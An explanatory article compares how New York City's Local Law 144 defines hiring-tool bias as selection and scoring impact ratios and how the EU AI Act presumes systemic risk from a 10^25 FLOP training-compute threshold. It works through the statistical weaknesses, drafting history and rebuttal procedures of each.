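# Legal definitions of what AI evaluations must measure, and their effects

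## What it means for a law to define what is measured

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define what an evaluation of an AI system must measure, or which systems must be evaluated. Without such a definition, the people who run the evaluation decide, and they often disagree because nobody can observe "bias" or "dangerous capability" directly. New York City and the European Union have each written such a definition.

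New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers to have an independent auditor test any automated employment decision tool (AEDT) for bias before they use it to screen job applicants. An AEDT is roughly any program that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially influences the decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then specified the calculation. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool advances applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by the highest one.

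The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. To identify those models, the Act relies on the amount of arithmetic used to train them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" unless the provider shows otherwise.

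New York's law uses a ratio of selection rates as a proxy for discrimination, and the EU's uses the number of operations in a model's training as a proxy for the risk of large-scale harm. Both are easy to measure, but connecting them to what lawmakers were worried about requires an assumption. Whether it helps to write a proxy into law depends first on what the law uses the definition for.

### Four jobs

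A scope definition settles which tools, models or firms a law covers. The scope of New York City's law depends largely on its requirement that an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets that test if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview is therefore outside the law and doesn't have to measure anything under it. The AI Act's scope wording is looser. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

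The measured property is the quantity that somebody must compute, report or compare with a limit. In New York it is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool moves forward 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is then 1.0, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, auditors replace the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

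The ratio does not show how far apart the two rates are. If 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is again 0.8. It is also 0.8 if 90 of 100 men and 72 of 100 women advance. The gap is 1 woman in 100 in the first case and 18 in 100 in the second.

A pass mark is a value that a product must meet to be lawful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes pass marks that safety regulators use in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

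Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978, US federal agencies treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. (The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced, it would be 0.78.) The city took its arithmetic from the same federal guidelines but did not adopt the cut-off. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions" when an employer's audit points to a disparate impact. The final rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 and the employer need only publish the figure.

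To enforce the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites reports of missing audits, summaries of results or notices to candidates on its complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. These omissions carry fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but a low ratio does not. A low ratio can still matter under ordinary discrimination law, which applies to AEDTs as it does to any hiring practice, but somebody has to bring that case separately.

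The EU's 10^25 threshold for training compute, by contrast, triggers further duties once a model crosses it. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, but it may still sell the model. Falling below the threshold does not certify that a model is safe. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do.

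Training compute does not measure harm. Two models with the same total may differ in their training data, their safeguards and what they will help a user do. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter, because a company can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. They would base decisions about extra safety measures mainly on capability tests. Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks" for judging capability but names no benchmark and sets no score. The EU law therefore attaches consequences to a number but leaves most of the measuring that follows to other documents, whereas New York's law prescribes the measurement but attaches no consequence to the result.

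### Where the definition sits

Those other documents differ a good deal in how hard they are to change.

Statutes are the hardest to change. Only the City Council can amend Local Law 144. A general amendment of the EU's AI Act requires a new law from the Parliament and the Council. One such law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed definitions, prohibitions and deadlines in July 2026 but kept the 10^25 figure.

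The Act sets the threshold but also provides a shorter way to change it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law on the Commission's own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by three more.

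On paper, then, a new compute threshold could take effect within months of the Commission's decision, but reaching that decision may take longer. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

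New York's formula is set by an agency rule. The statute requires a test of "disparate impact" but gives no method. The Department supplied the method after two drafts and two public hearings between September 2022 and April 2023, and could replace it by the same procedure without Council action.

Guidance is even easier to revise, since the agency that wrote it can publish a new version. It cannot override the law above it, so no Commission guideline can move the 10^25 line, but it can change an audit's results. In its question-and-answer document, the New York agency told auditors not to infer an applicant's race or sex from other data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that people who did not report those details then drop out of the bias analysis, and an employer with thousands of applicants may have too few usable records for a meaningful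 audit.

The EU's experience suggests that technical standards may be less flexible than they look, even though engineers write them and legislators do not vote on them. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays in standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes many hiring tools. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

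The Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models by that date. Instead, it points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which participants can revise without legislation. This flexibility comes with less legal certainty, because a provider that follows the code gets no presumption of conformity.

The person who runs the test decides whatever these texts leave open. Cen and Alur found that in New York this includes how to judge whether the data are statistically sufficient, how to construct test data when real records are too few, and whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rule exactly and publish different ratios for the same tool.

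### Validity, gaming and timing

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, brought the term into the debate on algorithms. Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" to mean something that people cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. They argue that many harms discussed as fairness problems come from a mismatch between the construct and how it is measured. They break validity into several questions, including whether the measure covers every relevant part of the concept, whether it agrees with other accepted measures, whether it predicts what it should, and what effects its use has.

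New York's scoring rate can miss large differences between groups. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the company Holistic AI warned that the metric for scoring tools "can be fooled by bimodal distributions", meaning scores that cluster around two values. For example, suppose two groups are the same size. Half of group A score 95 and half score 20, while half of group B score 55 and half score 45. The overall median lies between 45 and 55, so half of each group scores above it and both groups have an impact ratio of 1.0. Yet an employer that interviews only people who score over 90 would interview nobody from group B.

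The AI Act has its own validity test, at least as an aspiration. Under recital 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It is hard for a fixed number to meet this test for long, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that standard moves with every new release.

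A measure that is valid at first can also lose its validity because people respond to it. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. In hiring, a vendor could raise the women's ratio by letting more women through an early screen, only for them to be rejected at a later interview. An AI developer could stop training just short of 10^25 and improve its model by other means. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The pressure should be weaker where there is no pass mark, though an employer that has to publish its ratios still has a reputation to protect.

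Lawyers approach the same problem by distinguishing rules from standards. ("Standard" here means an open-ended legal test, not a technical standard.) Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) separates the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody must gather the information in advance, but standards take more work to apply, because every driver and every judge has to work out what "excessive" means. The more often a situation recurs, the more worthwhile it is to write a rule for it. The usual defect of a rule is that it catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

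Kaplow separated timing from the question of how finely a law distinguishes between cases, which he returned to in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A rule can be crude or elaborate. Some complaints about the 10^25 figure are really about one number being too simple, and a more detailed rule might answer them. The Act uses both a standard and a rule. The standard is the open-ended test of "high-impact capabilities", and the rule is the compute figure, which serves as a shortcut to that test.

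Defenders of fixed legal definitions say they limit disputes, because companies, auditors and regulators can apply the same test and know in advance what it requires. Some critics object that a measure can stay in force after researchers have found a better one. Others say the definitions reward compliance with the letter of the law, because a company can satisfy the wording while the harm the law targets continues unchanged.

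## How New York City's hiring law defined bias as a ratio

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in November 2021, required auditors to test for disparate impact but did not specify how. In US discrimination law, disparate impact is the effect of a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another.

The Council chose the groups. The law refers to the "component 1" categories, which larger US employers use to report their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They cover two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, one of which is "two or more races". Anyone who is Hispanic or Latino counts under that heading alone, whatever their race. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) supplied the rest of the definition.

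### From average scores to the median

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) introduced the selection rate and the impact ratio in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the first draft of the rules. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out in a comment that the impact ratio treats selection and rejection differently. If a tool advances 95% of men and 76% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. But it rejects 5% of men and 24% of women, so a woman is nearly five times as likely to be rejected. Oswald listed other statistics the city could use. Jiahao Chen, who runs an AI auditing consultancy, asked DCWP not to write any single metric into the rules. The payroll company ADP instead praised the draft's minimum requirements as "clear and achievable", and DCWP kept the ratio.

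Many hiring tools produce a score and leave the decision to a recruiter. For these tools, the first draft defined a group's ratio as its average score divided by the highest group average. In DCWP's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". White men have the highest average, 86, and Hispanic women average 47, so the ratio for Hispanic women is 47/86, or 0.55.

A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor adds 100 points to everybody's score, the applicants' ranking stays the same, but the Hispanic women's ratio becomes 147/186, or 0.79. TruEra, a company that makes software for testing AI models, had recommended using the share of each group scoring above the median instead. It later wrote, in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that this dealt with a scaling problem in the averages. Holistic AI, which also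 works on AI auditing, warned in response to the first draft that an average is of little use to an auditor when a few scores are extreme or when scores cluster around two values. It later argued that clustering causes the same problem for the median.

In December 2022, DCWP published its second draft, *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*, which replaced the averages with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the overall median. DCWP listed the new calculation among the changes it made in response to public comments but gave no reason for it. Adding 100 points to every score does not change a ratio of scoring rates, and one extreme score barely changes it.

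The new measure can still hide large gaps, as the earlier example of clustered scores showed. In effect, the auditor calculates what would happen if the employer advanced the top half of its applicants, which few employers do.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software scores 50 of each above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer has time for 20 interviews and offers them to the highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women. That means 16% of men and 4% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25, but the employer would still publish 1.0. If the software had picked the 20 people itself, the auditor would have used selection rates and reported 0.25. The published ratio therefore depends on whether the software or the recruiter chooses whom to interview, even when the same people get interviews.

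Real cut-offs can be much higher than the median. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one fiscal year, about 29 per position. An early screen may let through more people than a final decision does, but with this many applications per position it would rarely let through half.

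Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, asked DCWP to fix this by requiring the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles. It noted that auditors could calculate all four from data they already had, but DCWP kept only the median. In the example above, the 20 interviews went to the top tenth of 200 applicants, so the ratio at the 90th percentile would have been 0.25.

The word "above" also matters when a tool gives coarse scores. Suppose a tool rates people from one to five stars and the median is three. In one group of 100, 20 people get more than three stars and 60 get exactly three. In another group of 100, 10 get more than three and 70 get exactly three. The scoring rates are 20% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.5. If DCWP had written "at or above", both rates would be 80% and the ratio would be 1.0.

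### How the two measures perform

Filippi, Zannone, Hilliard and colleagues (2023) tested both of DCWP's measures for scoring tools in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*. They worked at Holistic AI, which had criticised the rules. They calculated a group's impact ratio at every possible cut-off, from accepting everybody to accepting nobody, and plotted the results as a curve. The median measure uses only the middle point of that curve.

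The first tests used invented score distributions. In one example, two groups both have an average and a median of 50, but one group's scores spread more widely. Both of DCWP's measures give 1.0 no matter how much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 5 and 15, which are within the range tested, about 1 person in 740 in the narrow group scores above 65, compared with about 1 in 6 in the wide group. An employer that interviewed only people who scored above 65 would see hardly anyone from the narrow group.

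In another example, the lower half of scores has the same distribution in both groups, centred on 30, but the upper half centres on 70 for one group and 80 for the other. The median lies between the lower and upper clusters, so the median measure is again close to 1.0, and the ratio of average scores is about 0.9. If the upper scores have a standard deviation of 4, 5% of the first group score above 75, compared with 45% of the second.

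These examples show that the measures can fail, but not how often they do. To investigate this, Filippi and colleagues studied a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed everyone who scored above 50. They had the sex and ethnicity of most candidates, 77,460 people in all. For each of the 20 combinations of model and characteristic, they checked whether the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on the same side of 0.8.

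The two disagreed in 4 of the 20 cases, all of them about ethnicity. The table gives the group on which they disagreed in each case. Its last two columns show measures that Filippi and colleagues proposed as replacements.

| Model and group | Average scores | Share above median | Real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
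| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

The median measure missed a ratio below 0.8 in three of 20 cases and wrongly indicated one in another, for model 2. The miss for model 1 was tiny (0.800 against an actual 0.786). Two substantial misses in 20 is a modest failure rate, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median measure should be most accurate. The measure might be further off for an employer that interviews only its top few percent of applicants.

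The ratios of average scores did worse, staying above 0.8 for every group in these four cases. That includes Black candidates under model 3, whose ratio was 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off. On this evidence, DCWP's change of formula was an improvement.

Both proposed replacements use the impact ratio at every cut-off. R(p) is a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all candidates, so the city's measure is R(0.5). AucDI is the average of R(p) over all values of p from 0 to 1. PfDI is the share of those values at which R(p) is at least 0.8. An auditor can also give some cut-offs more weight than others, using a weight π(p), and AucDI then becomes the integral of R(p)π(p) from 0 to 1. For example, an auditor who knows that employers reject about 90% of applicants can make π(p) large near 0.9. Filippi and colleagues weighted all cut-offs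 equally.

Neither measure clearly solves the problem. Filippi and colleagues suggested 0.8 as a provisional limit for both. At that limit, AucDI catches only one of the three missed cases, because good ratios at some cut-offs offset bad ones at others. PfDI catches all three, but in the same four cases it also flags three groups whose ratio at the real cut-off was above 0.8, including white candidates under model 2, whose ratio was 0.97. Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating several measures and accept that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should simply use it.

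### Which groups count

The first draft did not make clear whether auditors had to combine sex with race. DCWP's sample tables combined them, with separate rows for Black women and Black men, but the instructions required only a ratio "for each category". Holistic AI asked which DCWP meant. In the second draft, DCWP required ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

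The US Chamber of Commerce objected that federal guidelines usually compare sex and race separately and that applicants answer the two questions separately. The second point is weak because an employer that has both answers for the same person can combine them. The Chamber made a stronger point when it added that many employers and vendors don't collect data on either sex or race.

Combining the categories can reveal larger disparities than each category shows separately. In the final rule's "culture fit" example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, while Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Combining categories also produces very small groups. The example includes 12 Asian women, 3 of whom scored above the median. If one more had, their ratio would have been 0.44.

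Small groups can also distort every other group's ratio, because the highest rate is the denominator for all of them. In that example, the highest scoring rate is 75%, shared by Hispanic men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. The latter group has only four men. If the one who scored low had scored high, the highest rate would have been 100%. White men's ratio would then have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35.

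Several commenters had raised the problem of small numbers in the first round. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) noted that the draft set no minimum group size. Parity, an auditing company, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that publishing figures for very small groups "may imply discrimination when the evidence of discrimination is simply not there". Holistic AI suggested the two-standard-deviation rule, a test of whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

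DCWP chose a simpler solution for the final rule, which lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to National Law Review's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023), DCWP issued the rule on 6 April 2023 and announced that enforcement would begin on 5 July.

A group's share of the applicants is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable. The four Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the 168 applicants in the "culture fit" example, so the auditor has to include them. If a vendor has data on a million applicants, its auditor may leave out a group of 19,000 (1.9%), which is more than enough people for a precise estimate.

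The exclusion could also remove the figure a reader would look for. In another of the final rule's examples, a tool that screens résumés has 2,571 applicants with known sex and race. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17, who make up well under 2% of the applicants. There is a fair statistical case for leaving the figure out, because selecting one more of these women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

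The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection required the employer to publish the excluded group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it, so readers can still calculate the missing ratio with one division. The final rule also requires applicant numbers for every group whose scores are audited, as the auditing firm BABL AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had requested.

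The required tests do not cover age or disability, which have no headings on the federal form the Council chose. The law's phrase "include but not be limited to" left DCWP free to add tests, and the NYCLU urged it to do so. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, reported that age discrimination was the main subject of readers' comments on an article she co-wrote about hiring technology. Data & Society, a research institute, wanted the federal categories to be "a floor, not a ceiling". It told DCWP about an audit by journalists in which a tool that rates personality from video gave significantly different results when candidates wore glasses or a headscarf.

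Auditors need to know who belongs to each group, which is difficult in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, pointed out that people may not want to tell an employer about a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation. Chen added that each extra characteristic splits the sample further, until a published figure could describe one identifiable person. These objections are weaker for age, which most people would find less sensitive. DCWP required audits to cover only sex and race, but allowed auditors to cover more.

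The audit also doesn't have to test whether the tool picks good candidates. Stoyanovich and her co-workers had examined two products that infer personality from job applications. One of them, Crystal, often produced different profiles from the same résumé when they submitted it as a PDF and as plain text. A tool like that could still have excellent impact ratios, and a lottery with enough applicants would have them too. Parity described the opposite case, in which all the women who apply are well qualified and none of the men are. An accurate tool would then give the men a very low ratio. The impact ratio measures differences in outcomes between groups, and an auditor needs other evidence to tell whether the tool caused them by misjudging people.

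### Whose applicants count

The first draft did not specify which applicants an auditor should study. The second draft distinguished historical data, which an employer collects while using a tool on real candidates, from test data, which is any other data. Auditors must use historical data unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit. If they use test data, the employer has to explain why and describe where the data came from.

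Statisticians normally apply the word "significant" to a difference between groups, not to an audit. DCWP set no minimum sample size. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked whether the city would set one, but the final rule left that judgement to the auditor. The Chamber of Commerce wanted test data to be the default for audits that vendors commission, partly because several companies may hold the historical records and sharing them raises privacy concerns. DCWP rejected this, and the final rule bars an employer with enough data from three years of use from relying on test data.

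That employer may, however, rely on an audit that pools applicants from several companies if it has given the auditor its own historical data or has never used the tool before. ADP, which serves more than a million employers, welcomed pooled audits because separate audits of the same tool would repeat much of the work and burden small firms. Pooling also gives the auditor data on more people in small demographic groups, and it gives companies that are new to a tool an audit to use when they have no records of their own.

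The drawback is that a tool may work differently from one employer to the next. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants and use the same tool. At the first, the tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, so the women's ratio is 0.6. At the second, it advances 30% of men and 50% of women, so the men's ratio is 0.6. Together the employers have 200 men and 200 women, and the tool has advanced 80 of each, so both employers can publish a ratio of 1.0.

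Parity had warned that combining figures across types of job could hide bias in the same way. A tool might treat men and women equally for nursing posts but discriminate heavily in engineering, and the combined figures could still look acceptable.

Pooling employers' data can also produce a disparity that exists at none of them. For example, one company might advance 60% of both its male and female applicants, and receive applications from 90 men and 10 women. Another might advance 20% of both, and receive applications from 10 men and 90 women. The women's ratio is 1.0 at each company. In the pooled data, 56 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.43.

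CDT proposed three limits on the practice. An employer could use other companies' data only to supplement its own, and only as far as the auditor needed to draw meaningful conclusions. The audit would also have to distinguish the employer's data from everyone else's. Separate figures would have revealed the problem in all of these examples, provided each group was large enough to measure. DCWP adopted none of these limits. An employer must give the auditor its own data, but the auditor doesn't have to report separate results for those data.

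## How the EU AI Act tied systemic risk to a compute figure

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission wanted to regulate AI according to its use, with bans on a few uses and strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, which it expected to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications. A company that only supplied a model for somebody else's product had few obligations beyond cooperating with the product's maker, because the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as those that classify images. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how this approach changed.

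The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position as its presidency passed from one country to the next. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's draft of June 2022 extended some of the requirements for high-risk AI to it. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a version that kept this approach and left the details for later. Kutterer points out that a provider could have escaped the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

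The European Parliament took longer and went further, voting in June 2023 to regulate "foundation models", the term then in use, regardless of their size or how people used them. Providers would have had to test their models for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, reduce those risks, and involve independent experts.

### Two thresholds become one

Parliament, Council and Commission then had to agree on a single text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. They were making progress on a tiered scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models, when France, Germany and Italy opposed it in November 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their resistance to pressure from AI companies in the three countries. The three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to a Reuters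 report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that developers would have published data sheets on their models, including intended uses and bias study results, and would have had some leeway on sanctions.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, sent the other governments a compromise on 28 November. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this draft, the law would presume that a model belonged in the top tier if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if its provider had made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users to help identify dominant online platforms.

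The compute threshold was a proxy for what a model could do, while the threshold for business users was a proxy for how far a fault in the model would spread. A fairly weak model could have qualified solely because thousands of companies had built it into their products.

Eight days later, the drafters had dropped the second threshold. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) sets the compute figure at 10^25 and lists the number of business users as only one of several factors in an annex. The drafters seem to have been in a hurry, since one clause still refers to "points a) and b)" although they had deleted the old point (b), the test of reach.

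The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date methods. The December draft limited that duty to providers of top-tier models and added adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. As a result, the compute figure largely determined which companies had to carry out these evaluations.

Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours of a session that lasted more than 37 hours, and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted remained as a way for providers to show that they comply with binding rules.

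### Why 10^25

Neither draft gives a reason for its figure. Kutterer reports that compute entered the negotiations late and that the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold difference. She points to a July 2023 paper on "frontier" models that offered 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous capabilities. The US government used the same figure for reporting requirements in its October 2023 executive order. Kutterer found it unclear how the EU's lower figure related to the dangers described in the paper.

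The most likely explanation is that negotiators wanted the top tier to include models that already existed. GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train but fewer than 10^26. The November figure would have excluded it unless it qualified through its number of business users. This explanation is inferred from the timing, and the drafts don't confirm it.

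Both sides criticised the change. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, complained that negotiators had tightened a criterion it already opposed. It argued that developers were moving towards smaller models that need less hardware. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wanted a lower threshold, arguing that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP had safety and cybersecurity risks too serious to leave to self-regulation. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, later criticised the use of a one-dimensional compute threshold as a significant departure from the original proposal, which had avoided favouring any particular technology.

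### How a model enters the category

Article 3(64) of the final Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The December draft required both reach and harm, because it had "and" where the final text has "or".

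Article 51, published separately as the European Union's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

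Paragraph 2 contains the 10^25 presumption, which puts a model in the systemic-risk category under paragraph 1(a). Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasoning. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act took effect, and calls the figure an "initial threshold".

Under paragraph 3 of the December draft, the Commission "is empowered" to amend the threshold and add benchmarks. Under the final text, it "shall" do so when necessary, which the law firm Pinsent Masons reads as a statutory duty. The wording still leaves room to argue over when an update is necessary.

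For decisions under paragraph 1(b), the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. The December draft of that annex lists seven:

- the number of parameters, which are the values that a model adjusts during training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
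- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission would presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can only place a widely used model below the compute threshold in the top tier after weighing these criteria and deciding that it belongs there, whereas the November draft would have presumed that it did.

### Notification and rebuttal

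The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it intends to apply these provisions. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because providers allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. A provider planning to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing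 systemic risk and fine the provider.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. It can argue, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. In judging this argument, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The presumption is therefore easier to rebut at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 10^26, even if the two models have similar test scores.

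A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for that argument. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks, and the provider should count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce them.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

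### A circular definition

The definitions are circular. A model is in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. Kutterer calls the definitions "tautologically structured" and predicts that the ambiguity will encourage providers to contest their classification.

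None of these steps requires anyone to identify a harm. Some model is always the most advanced, so the category would have members even if every model were harmless. A dangerous model could also fall outside the definition of high-impact capabilities just because competitors released better ones. The Commission accepts that the standard moves, and writes in its guidelines that it does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities".

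The compute figure makes the definition usable, because a provider can calculate its model's training compute without knowing how competitors' models perform. But the figure stays the same while the most advanced models improve, so the presumption can cover models that the definition would not. The provider of a model that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no such review for a model classified through the compute presumption. Its provider has to submit its arguments against the classification with the notification, when the model is new and most likely to be among the most advanced.

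The Act also defines systemic risk separately from the test for deciding which models have it. Article 3(65) describes effects on the market, health, safety and rights, but Article 51(1)(a) does not require anyone to show that a model could cause them. Recital 111 connects the definition to the test through the assumption that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

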